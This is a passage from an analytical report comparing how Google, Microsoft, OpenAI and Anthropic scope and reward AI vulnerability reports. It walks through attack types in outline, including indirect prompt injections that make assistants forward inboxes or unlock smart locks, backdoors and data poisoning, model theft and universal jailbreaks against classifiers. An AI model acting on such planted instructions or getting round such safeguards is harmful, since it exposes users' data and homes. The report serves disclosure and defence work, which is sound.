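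Some AI failures do have a discrete fix. At DEF CON, the judges discovered that the organizers had connected WildGuard to OLMo more permissively than the judges expected. When the filter detected a harmful request, the system passed the request back to OLMo with added instructions to refuse, instead of returning a fixed refusal. OLMo did not always follow those instructions, which made the system easier to jailbreak. The remedy was an ordinary software change, but the participants could not see how the filter worked, so to them a bad setting looked the same as a weakness in the model. Researchers usually cannot tell whether a problem has a discrete fix, so a rule that depends on this makes them guess how the product works inside.

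OpenAI's position that model problems "cannot be fixed directly" is a reasonable objection to paying for reports one at a time. Researchers could keep submitting new wordings without bringing the company any closer to a solution, and it might do better to spend the money on research. The objection does not justify ignoring the reports, though, because a company can respond in other ways. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) distinguishes between patching, remediating and mitigating a vulnerability. Remediation includes both patching and shutting a system down. Mitigation reduces how often an attack succeeds or how much harm it does, but leaves the underlying weakness in place. David C's advice to limit what an email assistant may do is a mitigation.

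Bieringer and colleagues propose that organizations collect harmful prompts and other inputs and share them in batches, which they call disclosure datasets. Developers could use each batch to strengthen the next version of their systems. Batches might also help researchers decide when to publish, since the custom of waiting for a fix gives no guidance when no complete fix is coming. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* raised the question of whether people should presume AI systems vulnerable until proven secure, which would make private disclosure unnecessary. Skipping private disclosure would suit general weaknesses that everyone knows about, but it would be a bad policy for a new attack on a particular product whose maker could still limit the damage.

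### Whether it gives an attacker anything new

Triagers compare what an attacker can do with a flaw and without it. A flaw that works only after an attacker has full control of a computer is rarely worth much, because the attacker can already do anything on that computer. Similarly, a page that displays public information is not leaking it, because anyone can already see it. In ordinary software the comparison is usually easy, because permissions define what each person can do.

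A triager can't check permissions to determine what somebody could have learned or written without a chatbot. Both Google and OpenAI exclude harmful answers that are already available online. For a single fact, a triager can check this with a quick search. But a model can also gather scattered facts, explain them to a beginner and answer follow-up questions about what went wrong, which may help a beginner a lot even if it doesn't help an expert. Measuring the difference properly would mean comparing people who have the model with similar people who have only a search engine. Researchers can't be expected to run that experiment for a bug report, and triagers don't have time for it.

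Scale creates the same difficulty. A chatbot that writes one fraudulent email adds very little, because anyone can write one. But a chatbot that writes 10,000 emails, each adapted to its recipient, may make a new kind of fraud affordable. A triager who looks only at the single example in the report will miss this. The comparison can also become circular when several companies sell similar products, because each can exclude the same problem by saying that the answer is available from its competitors.

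The argument for the exclusion is that the harm would occur anyway. Engineers who spend time stopping a chatbot from repeating an encyclopedia have less time to fix assistants that leak private mail. Some companies go further and accept a small additional risk because removing it would make the product worse, which is GitHub's reason in the table of exclusions. Both arguments are sound for rude language and isolated facts. They are less persuasive for detailed, interactive help with something dangerous, because a particular person may not be able to put the pieces together even if each one is public. For those cases, a company could estimate what the same person could have done in the same time without the product.

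### Whether to report to the app maker or the model maker

Even when a report passes all five tests, the researcher may not know which company should receive it, because many AI applications depend on another company's model. Suppose a travel company's assistant reads customers' email to find their bookings, and a hidden instruction in one message makes it forward the rest of the inbox. The travel company gave the assistant access to the mailbox and permission to send messages, but the model maker trained the model that obeyed the instruction, so each could plausibly describe the problem as the other's.

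Ordinary software has a version of this problem, since most programs contain code from outside libraries. But engineers can usually trace a bug to a particular library and wait for its maintainers to fix it. With AI, Bieringer and colleagues write, the cause may be bad training data, reused model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or the code around the model, and it may be impossible to prove which. They also cite research showing that people tend to assume security is another team's responsibility. Even within one company, it may be unclear whether the AI team or the security team should respond.

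The app maker often cannot repair the model. CERT/CC notes that a system may be hard to update if it depends on a specific version of a third party's model, and that a vendor may find it difficult to examine a model it received as an opaque object. The model maker often cannot judge how serious the problem is. Bieringer and colleagues compare two vision systems that confuse red with green. The error is a nuisance in a supermarket checkout that identifies apples, but it could be fatal in a self-driving car.

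Researchers often test products from companies that are less prepared than model providers to receive these reports. Piao and colleagues found that 48% of model providers mentioned AI problems in their disclosure policies, compared with 17% of other AI vendors. They suggest that dependence on other companies' models may explain the gap. They recommend that app makers either run a disclosure program and forward relevant reports to the model provider, or name the AI services they use and direct researchers to those companies' policies.

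In the travel company's case, the app maker should receive the report first, because it can revoke the assistant's permission to send mail that same day and find out whose messages the assistant forwarded. The model maker should receive it too if the same weakness appears when the researcher uses the model directly. If a jailbreak works equally well on the model without the app, the model maker should receive the report first, because the app maker can do little except add a filter. This rule is only useful if the researcher knows which model the app uses, and many companies do not disclose that. The researcher may also need permission from both companies, since one company's safe harbor does not bind the other.

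The same problem is larger when a weakness affects many models. Longpre and colleagues found that a researcher has to notify every affected company, usually through a different form for each, and found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centers that would label each report and send it to subscribers. Meta, for example, could subscribe to reports about its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency to reports about effects on cybersecurity.

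Longpre and colleagues built a reporting system, FLARE-AI, that lets a user fill in one form and send the report to model developers, government agencies and independent bodies, which can then coordinate a response among the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Researchers therefore don't have to identify the one correct recipient. However, FLARE-AI does not oblige any recipient to accept the report, and each company still applies its own scope.

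## Google's rules for AI reports

In October 2023, Google published a table showing which AI reports it would accept and which it would refuse. In October 2025, it moved AI reports into a separate program with new rules, partly because the first arrangement had confused researchers.

### The 2023 table

Google (2023) sorted AI attacks into five categories and accepted only some cases in each. Acceptance usually depended on how the attack affected a victim or how sensitive the leaked material was.

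| Category | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt attacks | Injections that victims cannot see and that change their account or assets; injections into tools whose output decides something that directly affects users; extraction of a system prompt containing sensitive information | Jailbreaks, hallucinations and other bad content in the user's own session |
| Training data extraction | Recovery of sensitive, non-public items | Recovery of public or nonsensitive items |
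| Model manipulation | Hidden triggers or tampered training data, if the model's output changes a victim's account or data | The same attacks without that effect |
| Adversarial perturbation | Inputs that reliably fool a security control in a way an attacker can exploit | Wrong outputs with no compelling attack scenario |
| Model theft | The exact design or weights of a confidential model | Approximate copies, or anything from a non-confidential model |

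In the first category, three researchers who each report a "prompt injection" could get different answers. If the first planted text in a shared document that makes an assistant delete the reader's files, Google would accept the report, because the victim cannot see the attack and loses something. If the second planted text that makes the assistant summarize the document in the voice of a pirate, the report would fail the condition, because nothing in the reader's account changes. If the third typed instructions that make the assistant swear, Google would also reject the report, because the attack only produces content in the researcher's own session.

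Google also accepted prompt injections that did not change an account if they affected tools whose answers people use to make decisions, such as a hidden line in a CV that gets a screening tool to recommend the applicant. Extracting a system prompt counted only if it revealed something sensitive, so the same method could lead to a valid report on one Google product but not on another.

The table had no specific row for one serious case, in which planted text makes an assistant reveal a private document to a stranger. The victim's account may look unchanged afterward, and no tool has made a decision about anyone. A researcher would have had to rely on a general row near the end of the table, which covered any other behavior that clearly met Google's qualifications for a security or abuse issue. Google would very likely have accepted the report, but the researcher could not have learned that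 from the rows on prompt attacks.

A model that recites an unpublished phone number from its training data has leaked something sensitive, while one that recites an encyclopedia has not. The condition on training data is hard to meet, however, because researchers cannot see that data and a model can also invent a plausible phone number. Google's name for the category, "membership inference", adds to the difficulty because the term normally means working out whether a particular item was in the training data, without necessarily recovering its text.

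Model manipulation covers two attacks. In one, a hidden trigger (a "backdoor") makes the model misbehave whenever a particular input appears. In the other, an attacker tampers with the training data to influence the model's answers to other people. Google accepted reports of either only when the product used the model's output to change a victim's account or data. Training a model to repeat a lie about a politician to every user would not have qualified.

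Adversarial perturbation means altering an input so that the model gets it badly wrong. Google would have accepted a report of an altered file that slips past a malware scanner, but not one of an altered cat photo that the model labels as a dog. For model theft, Google required an exact result, so a researcher who trained an imitation on a model's answers would not have qualified, even if the imitation worked nearly as well.

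Google excluded reports of harm that people could already do with other tools. This covered answers available online and the use of an AI product to find a vulnerability in open-source software, which public code-scanning programs could already do. The vulnerability example soon became outdated. In its October 2025 announcement, Google credited its own AI systems with finding previously unknown vulnerabilities in well-tested software. Exclusions based on what other tools can do therefore need revision as AI products improve.

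As of March 2025, Google's rewards for abuse-related reports that met these conditions ranged from $100 to $13,337, depending on ratings for impact and probability. Impact reflected the possible loss of privacy or money, other harm to users, and the number of people at risk. Probability reflected what the attacker needed beforehand, such as a victim's ID, and how likely the victim was to notice. A report rated high on both earned up to $13,337, and one rated medium on both earned $1,337. A report rated low on both earned only a credit in Google's hall of fame. Researchers therefore had to guess both ratings as well as whether Google would accept the report.

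### What researchers asked for

In the first year, Google received more than 140 reports about generative AI products and paid more than $50,000 for them, according to its *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. About one in six reports led a product team to reduce the problem, which is similar to the rate across all Google's reward programs. So AI reports were not unusually poor once researchers had read the table, but the rate doesn't count people the table discouraged from reporting.

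Researchers mostly wanted Google to accept more kinds of problems, especially jailbreaks. Google agreed that jailbreaks have real, negative effects, but gave two reasons for refusing them besides the difficulty of assessing harm in a user's own session. First, it pays only the first person to report a bug, and it could not tell when two jailbreaks were the same. If two researchers got the same forbidden answer with different wording, Google would have to decide whether to pay one or both. Second, it thought any model might have infinitely many possible jailbreaks, so preventing them all might not be feasible.

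Duplicates are a problem only when a company pays for each finding. The company can still read the reports or hire people to study the problems they describe. Google seems to have recognized this, because it planned to give selected researchers grants to explore jailbreaks and other excluded problems. It hoped to learn from them how to rate a jailbreak's impact and recognize duplicates. It did not promise to widen the scope.

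Google also said it had trouble with reports it accepted. Reviewers sometimes could not reproduce a problem even from a well-written report with a clear video. When they failed, they did not know whether they had made a mistake, the report was wrong, or the behavior happened only about once in a hundred tries. Google said it would look for ways to collect the missing technical details without compromising users' privacy.

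Some researchers were unsure whether they were allowed to look for problems at all. Google's prohibited use policy for generative AI forbids certain kinds of content, and a person testing safeguards may produce that content on purpose. Google replied that the policy makes exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic work, and that its reward rules and the policy complement each other. This answer helps researchers with a clear purpose, but they had to ask for it because they could not easily tell how the two documents fit together.

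### The October 2025 program

Jason Parsons and Zak Bennett, security engineering managers at Google, explained the company's new AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes them saying that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear" and reports that they said there had been confusion about how Google handled AI-related abuse issues.

The old arrangement made that confusion likely because Google had put its guidance for obvious security findings, such as a planted email that altered a victim's account, in the abuse program, which had its own reward grid.

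The new program has one set of rules and one panel, which pays the higher reward if a finding counts as both an abuse issue and a security issue. Researchers can still mislabel a finding, but the mistake should no longer cost them money.

The program covers problems in which interaction with a language model or another generative AI system is an integral part, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. A flaw in an AI product's login page would presumably stay in Google's general program, because an attacker could exploit it without using the model. Researchers must verify their findings themselves and explain in plain language which in-scope threat they demonstrate.

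Google labels two of its eight categories with an S and six with an A, apparently for security and abuse. The table gives the highest base reward in each category, before any bonus, as SecurityWeek and the news aggregator Particle News reported it.

| Category | What the attacker achieves | Highest base reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue actions | Changes a victim's account or data, with a clear security impact | $20,000 |
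| Sensitive data exfiltration | Extracts sensitive information without the user's approval | $15,000 |
| Phishing enablement | Puts lasting, convincing fake content on a Google-branded page that other users see, with no warning that a user wrote it | $5,000 |
| Model theft | Extracts a model's parameters, another word for its weights | $5,000 |
| Context manipulation | Alters a victim's AI environment in a lasting way | $5,000 |
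| Access control bypass | Gets around limits on who can reach data | Less than $5,000 |
| Unauthorized usage | Switches on features without authorization | Less than $5,000 |
| Cross-user denial of service | Persistently stops the product from working for other people | Less than $5,000 |

In 2023 Google grouped reports mainly by attack technique and added conditions about the effects. In 2025 it named most categories after the effects. A planted email and a tampered training set now belong to the same category if both let an attacker change a victim's account. Leaks of private data, which had no row under prompt attacks in 2023, now earn the second-highest reward. Piao and colleagues found that companies apply this kind of rule, which describes the security goal at stake, most consistently to AI problems.

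Rewards also depend on the product. Google's flagship tier consists of the AI features in Google Search, the Gemini apps, and the core Workspace applications, such as Gmail, Drive and Calendar. The standard tier includes AI Studio (where developers try out Google's models), the coding agent Jules, and non-core Workspace applications. A third tier covers most other AI features in Google products. Google pays up to $20,000 for reports of rogue actions in flagship products and up to $15,000 in standard ones. For sensitive data exfiltration, it pays up to $15,000 in either of these tiers and up to $10,000 in the third.

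Bonuses for the quality and novelty of a report can raise a single payment to $30,000. The base amount alone is about one and a half times the abuse program's maximum payment earlier in 2025. Researchers can also estimate a reward from the category and product, without guessing how a panel will rate probability and impact.

Under the new rules, Google still has to judge whether a security impact is "clear" and whether a fake page is convincing enough to deceive people. For example, an assistant that adds an unwanted entry to somebody's calendar has changed the victim's data, but a reviewer might consider the entry only a nuisance. The researcher now knows that the dispute is about harm to the victim, which a demonstration can address.

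### Whether Google pays for prompt injection

Some press reports got the program's most important boundary wrong. SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine both reported that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues (cases where a model behaves differently from what its developers intended) were out of scope.

Google excluded direct but not indirect prompt injection. Particle News reported that one of Google's examples of a qualifying report is an indirect prompt injection that unlocks a smart lock through Google Home, the company's system for controlling household devices. Briefly's *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs*, a digest of another press report, lists the same attack as an example of a rogue action, the category with the highest reward.

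The example is realistic. According to the newsletter OODA Loop, an attacker could use an earlier flaw to open smart shutters and turn off the lights with a malicious Google Calendar event. Such a flaw gives someone else partial control of the victim's home, which is more serious than a chatbot writing something rude.

OODA Loop made the opposite mistake in the same item. It linked to a report and wrote that Google was offering up to $30,000 for prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues. A researcher could therefore read in one place that Google paid for all three and in another that it paid for none. Whether Google pays for a prompt injection depends on the kind of injection and what it does.

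SecurityWeek's article also listed attacks that modify a victim's account or data as in scope. Readers could have used this to correct the error, but only if they knew that planted text is a common way to make an assistant carry out such attacks. Someone who studies indirect injections and read only the exclusion might not have reported a $20,000 finding, although there is no evidence that this happened.

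The term "prompt injection" caused much of the confusion because it covers both attacks on the user and attacks by the user. It may also mislead researchers about some direct injections. If a user typed an instruction that made an assistant reveal another customer's messages, Google would presumably treat the report as sensitive data exfiltration, because it defines that category by the leak. The effect of an attack is therefore a better guide to whether Google accepts a report than the name of the technique.

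### Where content issues go

Google gives three main reasons for sending content issues to each product's feedback function. First, it runs its reward programs to obtain reports of security vulnerabilities and abuse, and to reward them quickly. Second, the feedback function records details that written reports often lack, including the model version and the user's context. Third, Google's AI safety teams use those details to diagnose the behavior and change the whole model's training over the long term, so they rarely need to fix the one reported answer.

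The second reason fits the trouble Google's reviewers had reproducing problems, since a button inside the product can capture what a researcher cannot see. The third reason also fits the problem better than an ordinary bounty does, because one more example may be useful for training without being worth a separate payment.

Researchers who use the feedback function give up the reward, and Google did not promise in its announcement to answer them. A person who spends a week showing that a model reliably gives dangerous instructions may never learn whether anyone read the report, whether Google considers the behavior acceptable, or when it would be safe to publish. In the reward program, by contrast, a security engineer reviews the report, and Google follows its usual practice on disclosure.

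Google's reasons do not fully answer this objection. Researchers should report from inside the product because Google needs the technical details, but Google could collect those details and still reply. It does not pay for every jailbreak because duplicates are hard to recognize, but it could acknowledge a report without deciding who was first. Replying to everyone would be expensive if most feedback is ordinary complaints about bad answers. Google could reply only to people who document a systematic failure, just as the judges at the DEF CON event reserved their larger rewards for such people.

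Google's category of content issues includes both a wrong date in a summary and output that could help somebody cause mass harm. Few people need a reply about a wrong date. The lack of a reply is a much more serious concern with the second kind, because the feedback function gives the researcher no obvious way to mark a report as urgent.

### Payments and rule changes in 2026

Much of the $430,000 that Google had paid for AI reports by October 2025 seems to have come from an invitational event in Tokyo that April, its first live hacking event devoted to AI. Researchers there submitted more than 70 reports and earned over $400,000, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. That is roughly $5,700 per report, compared with about $360 in the first year of the public rules.

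The first year's $50,000 and Tokyo's $400,000 add up to more than the $430,000 total. Google may have counted some of the Tokyo rewards separately or paid them later. Either way, the public scope accounted for little of the total. Invited researchers could presumably ask Google's staff questions, and the organizers could choose the targets, so the event is weak evidence of how well outsiders understood the published table.

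Payments under the new program rose quickly. *Google*, heise online's news report on the company's figures, puts 2025 payments for AI vulnerabilities at $890,000, including $390,000 from the new program in less than three months. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* gives the same total but $350,000 for the new program. AI reports earned about 5% of the $17.1 million Google paid across all its programs. The increase could reflect clearer rules, higher rewards, more AI products or more people looking, but the totals are not enough to tell these causes apart.

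During 2025, Google also added reward categories for problems in AI features to its Chrome browser program, which is separate from its AI program. A researcher who finds a flaw in an assistant built into Chrome may therefore have to read two sets of Google rules.

In 2026 Google also changed several neighboring programs because researchers were using AI to find and write up bugs. Google said in *Expanding Transparency* that it was receiving 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and that the average report had become three times as long. The program for Google's open-source software stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities on October 1, 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of them invalid, and promised an update in the first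 quarter of 2027. Meanwhile, it asked researchers to send their findings to its other reward programs, or to a program that pays for security improvements to its open-source code.

The pause shows that a company can narrow its scope for reasons unrelated to how serious a problem is. On October 1, Google closed one channel for reporting vulnerabilities in its open-source code because reviewers could not keep up.

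Another change could help researchers understand how Google applies its rules. Google will automatically publish reports that are submitted on or after December 1, 2026 and earn at least $10,000 from its main reward program, the Google & Alphabet program. It will wait at least 30 days after the fix and at least 7 days after telling the researcher about the reward. Researchers may stay anonymous and propose edits. Until now, outsiders have had to infer much of Google's practice from its rules and from what researchers chose to publish.

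The benefit for AI researchers is uncertain because Google's announcement did not mention the AI program. Even if Google applied the same policy to that program, the threshold would exclude most reports in the six categories that pay $5,000 or less. The policy also exempts special events and grants that may involve unreleased products, which could include events like the one in Tokyo. It applies only to reports that Google has rewarded, so researchers would not see the refusals, from which they could learn the most about the limits of the scope. Google expects the first reports to appear in early 2027.

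## Microsoft's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules compared

Microsoft extended its "bug bar", the scale it uses to rate the severity of vulnerabilities, to AI-specific problems two months before Google published its 2023 table. OpenAI and Anthropic kept most model behavior out of their public bounties and paid selected researchers to look for the most dangerous jailbreaks. All three companies have revised their rules since. These companies and Google would give different answers on four of the five sample reports.

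### Microsoft's severity classification

In August 2023, Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* introduced three families of AI vulnerability:

- In inference manipulation, an attacker changes the model's response to a particular request but leaves the model itself alone. Examples are instructions hidden in an email and an image altered so that the model misreads it.
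- In model manipulation, an attacker tampers with the training data, the training code or the model's design, so that the finished model misbehaves.
- In inferential information disclosure, an attacker uses the model's answers to work out something confidential, such as whether a person's record was in the training data, what another user typed, or the model's weights.

Microsoft already had categories for many other problems with AI systems. For example, copying a model's weights from a badly configured storage account is ordinary information disclosure. The new family applies only if the attacker reconstructs the weights by querying the model.

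Microsoft set a threshold for each family. Getting text into someone's prompt counted as a vulnerability only if the text substantially changed the model's behavior. An instruction that made the model do a completely different task counted, but adding irrelevant information did not. Tampering with training had to have a demonstrable effect on the finished model, such as a backdoor that survived training. For inferences about confidential data, the attacker had to reach a sufficient level of confidence, which Microsoft did not quantify.

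Microsoft also excluded attacks that affected only the attacker, such as a manipulated answer that nobody else sees. Its rule on tampering with training data covered more cases than Google's. It required only that the tampering could affect other users, so a model trained to repeat a lie to everyone might have qualified.

Microsoft has since dropped the model manipulation family. According to the revision history of its *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the company's AI assistant, Microsoft removed this type from the reward table on September 16, 2025 to match the classification. It did not explain there why it had dropped the family. Someone who found a way to poison a Microsoft model would now have to argue that the problem fits an ordinary category, such as tampering, or rely on the company's right to classify problems that the document does not cover.

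As of June 2026, Microsoft classifies prompt injection by what the attack does and how much the victim has to do. The table's last column shows what the Copilot program pays for a high-quality report of inference manipulation.

| Effect of the injected instructions | Victim's part | Rating | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker takes another user's data or performs privileged actions as that user | None | Critical | $8,000 |
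| The attacker takes another user's data or performs privileged actions as that user | One or more clicks, or some other interaction | Important | $4,000 |
| The attacker only influences the model's output | Any | Content-related issue, with no severity rating | None |

Suppose an attacker sends three companies emails containing the same hidden sentence. At the first company, the AI assistant processes new mail automatically and forwards the inbox to the attacker, so the problem is rated Critical. At the second, mail leaks only if the reader clicks a link in the assistant's summary, so the problem is rated Important. At the third, the assistant writes a strange summary and nothing else happens, so the problem is classed as a content-related issue.

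The rating still leaves some room for dispute. Many assistants read an email only when the user asks for a summary. The classification gives clicks as its only example of user interaction and does not explain whether this ordinary request also counts, though the answer could halve the reward.

The reward also depends on how a report is classified. The Copilot program pays up to $12,000 for information disclosure and up to $30,000 for code injection, in which attackers run their own program code. If a report qualifies for several rewards, Microsoft pays the highest one. Researchers who find a prompt injection that leaks private files therefore have good reason to describe the leak as well as the injection. Microsoft also asks researchers to include the conversation's ID number, which should help triagers find the exchange that caused the problem.

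Other exclusions are harder to apply. Microsoft usually does not pay for a type of vulnerability if it is already investigating broad mitigations for it, but researchers cannot see what Microsoft is investigating. Microsoft also tells researchers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's model directly to OpenAI, but someone testing Copilot from outside may not know whether the fault is in the model or in Microsoft's software. OpenAI's public programs also do not accept jailbreaks.

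### Content-related issues at Microsoft

In 2023, Microsoft advised researchers to use a product's feedback channel if a problem affected only themselves. Its current classification marks content-related issues as in or out of scope for investigation. Researchers submit these issues through the same portal as vulnerabilities, under the heading "AI derived harm", but the Copilot program does not pay for them.

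Microsoft's eleven categories range from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to offensive language. Weapons content has to include information not readily available to the public. "Malicious uses" covers output that significantly reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to do harm. Microsoft also considers how deep the answer goes and how the user interacted with the model. It mainly covers finished services rather than experiments. The security team cannot accept reports of child sexual abuse material, which people have to report through the product or Microsoft's general reporting page.

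Microsoft pays nothing for these reports, so duplicate jailbreaks are less of a problem for it than they were for Google. Microsoft says it uses the submissions to revise its standards, so even a duplicate may help by showing that a problem is common. However, without severity ratings, researchers can't easily predict how urgently Microsoft will treat a report about weapons compared with one about swearing.

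### OpenAI's two public bounties

OpenAI excluded model behavior from the security bounty it opened in 2023. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* reported that researchers had to submit model safety issues through a separate form, because investigating them takes extensive specialist research. A day after OpenAI announced the bounty, Fortune (2023) reported that 14 ordinary vulnerabilities had already been identified, with an average payment of $1,287.50.

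OpenAI still held this position in November 2025, arguing that engineers cannot fix such issues directly. On its Bugcrowd page, it put a warning in capital letters above the section on model issues, telling readers to stop and not skim. Excluded issues included getting the model to say bad things, explain how to do bad things or write malicious code. OpenAI made an exception for content issues that also had a directly verifiable security impact on a product in scope.

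The page was most helpful about false alarms. ChatGPT can run Python code in a sandbox isolated from the rest of OpenAI's systems, and some researchers may think they have broken into a server when they are only using this feature. OpenAI described what the inside of the sandbox looks like and required anyone who claimed to have escaped to include details of the machine they had reached, so researchers could check their findings before submitting them. OpenAI also extended its safe harbor to research on model issues that followed the policy, although it did not pay for reports of those issues.

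The Safety Bug Bounty of March 2026 accepts some of the problems that the security program had turned away. OpenAI divides them into three groups:

- Agentic risks cover attacks in which a third party's text hijacks a user's agent, disallowed actions that an OpenAI agent performs at scale on OpenAI's own website, and other potentially harmful actions by an agent. The group includes risks from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools.
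- OpenAI's proprietary information covers output that reveals proprietary information about a model's reasoning, and other vulnerabilities that expose the company's secrets.
- Account and platform integrity covers ways around the controls against bots, manipulation of the signals OpenAI uses to decide which accounts to trust, and evasion of restrictions and bans.

Some of these problems would not count as vulnerabilities under a strict security test. For example, a banned user who gets back onto ChatGPT has not necessarily read anyone's data. Google would probably call this an abuse risk. In the agentic group, a feature can cause harm while working as designed.

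According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the program covers products including the Atlas browser, the Codex coding agent, and Operator, an agent that carries out tasks for the user. It pays up to $7,500 for a report that describes a severe, consistently reproducible problem and clearly recommends a fix. OpenAI's 50% reproducibility requirement applies specifically to hijacked agents, and the earlier calculation showed that a handful of attempts is too few to check it reliably.

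Researchers must use OpenAI's security program to report access to data or features beyond their permissions. Many reports of hijacked agents would fit both this program and the safety program, since an agent that forwards private mail exposes data to someone with no right to see it. OpenAI's two triage teams may therefore move a report between the programs, so a researcher who chooses the wrong one may not have to start again. The move could affect the payment, because the security program offered up to $20,000 when it opened, compared with $7,500 for the safety program. Google avoids this problem by having one panel pay the higher of two possible rewards.

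OpenAI has changed its position only in part, since jailbreaks are still out of scope. Its announcement is unclear about serious ones. One sentence excludes jailbreaks without qualification, but another excludes general ways around the content rules "without demonstrable safety or abuse impact", which suggests that a method with such an impact might qualify. OpenAI may also reward problems outside its listed categories if they offer a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". In 2023, the lack of a discrete fix was a reason to exclude model safety issues altogether, but OpenAI can now consider whether the problem in a particular report has one.

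### OpenAI's private campaigns on biological risks

OpenAI pays for some jailbreaks in private programs. The first of two recent campaigns, the *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got the model to answer all ten of OpenAI's biological and chemical safety questions. The prompt had to work from a new chat without triggering moderation. The first team to get all ten answered with several prompts would receive $10,000.

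OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened for applications in April 2026, offered the same top reward for five questions and covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex. On July 9, OpenAI (2026) announced it would turn this campaign into an ongoing private program and double the reward to $50,000. Applicants must give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement.

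The fixed set of questions makes a jailbreak much easier to judge, because OpenAI has already decided which answers matter. Requiring a single prompt to work on every question also excludes most of the minor variations that could fill a public program. But the program is open only to accepted applicants, so an ordinary user who comes across a serious biological jailbreak would have to apply and wait, or report it through a public channel without a reward.

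### Anthropic's public bounty and jailbreak programs

On May 7, 2026, Anthropic moved its vulnerability disclosure to a public bounty on HackerOne, another platform that hosts such programs. It had previously run a disclosure program there whose policy did not mention rewards (Anthropic, 2026). That policy excluded adversarial testing of its models and content issues with prompts and responses.

Anthropic's new policy covers vulnerabilities in the company's infrastructure and code, and excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Researchers can email reports of these excluded problems to a separate address, with enough detail for Anthropic to replicate them. The policy does not mention prompt injection. If an agent follows instructions hidden in a document, that could count as a problem with the model's responses, which is out of scope, or as a vulnerability in the product around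 the model. According to TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*, Anthropic treats data theft through this kind of attack as reportable, but researchers would have difficulty learning that from the policy alone.

Anthropic's policy addresses some cases that other companies leave vague. If a report shows that users did not know about a behavior the company expected, and Anthropic responds only by describing the risk in its documentation, the researcher may receive $100. Anthropic also warns that it is working on a general fix for ways around the permission prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent, and that it will probably close reports about them as duplicates. Unlike Microsoft, it names the problem, so researchers can decide whether to spend time on it.

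Anthropic has run a series of separate programs for jailbreaks. In August 2024, it offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as chemical and biological weapons. A universal jailbreak consistently gets past a model's safeguards across many topics, so it does more damage than a trick that gets one forbidden answer. A later campaign raised the maximum to $25,000. Both programs tested safeguards that Anthropic had not yet released.

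Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) gives the current terms, dated March 16. The ongoing program pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets past Constitutional Classifiers, filters that work alongside the model to block dangerous material. Participants receive a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a version of the latest model for testing. Anthropic pays more when the model's answers are more detailed and accurate.

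As at OpenAI, researchers have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may not publish any jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it. Keeping a method for obtaining weapons information secret is reasonable while it works, but harder to justify afterwards, since other developers could learn from it. In its public bounty, by contrast, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks them to coordinate the timing.

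In July 2026, Anthropic added a way for researchers to submit cybersecurity jailbreaks in its model Claude Fable 5 for review through HackerOne. The announcement did not mention payment. Anthropic also published a draft scale that rates the severity of these jailbreaks from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). According to Quartz (2026), it was working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

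The score combines how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker can find it. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, the finding is informational regardless of the other factors. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Before any other tool could find Log4Shell, a jailbreak that let a model find it would have been severe. The same jailbreak would add nothing today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

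Under its draft severity scale, Anthropic may raise a jailbreak's rating if no mitigation is likely soon, because attackers will be able to use it for longer. Bounty programs often refuse reports of problems that have no likely fix. Both rules make sense, since the scale measures danger and the bounty rule measures what the company gets for its money. But a company that uses only the bounty rule may never hear about problems that the scale would rate highest.

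Anthropic proposed the scale as a common language for developers and governments. If a company also used it to set rewards, careful researchers could earn less for the same finding, because a jailbreak gets the lowest score for ease of discovery if a trusted researcher has kept it confidential and the highest if it is already public.

### The five reports under four sets of rules

The table applies the public rules to the five sample reports. "Accepted" means the company's vulnerability program would investigate the report, with or without payment. "Refused" includes reports that the company wants sent through a feedback button, form or email address instead. For Google, the table uses the October 2025 categories as SecurityWeek reported them and the 2023 rule on system prompts.

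| Report | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmful instructions | Refused: jailbreaks are content issues | Accepted without payment if the information is not readily available | Refused: jailbreaks are out of scope | Refused: harmful content is out of scope |
| B: mail sent to a stranger | Accepted: leaks sensitive information without the user's approval | Accepted: takes another user's data | Accepted if it works at least 50% of the time | Accepted, but the written policy does not mention prompt injection |
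| C: revealed system prompt | Unclear: the 2023 table required sensitive content, and the 2025 categories do not mention system prompts | Refused: not a vulnerability | Unclear: the prompt may be proprietary information | Refused: Anthropic does not try to prevent it |
| D: falsehood about a person | Refused: content issue | Unclear: false content qualifies if it is meant to deceive | Refused: hallucinations are out of scope | Refused: hallucinations are out of scope |
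| E: deleted files | Refused: the category covers attacks | Unclear: the severity ratings assume an attacker | Accepted if the harm is plausible and material | Unclear: depends on what the user allowed |

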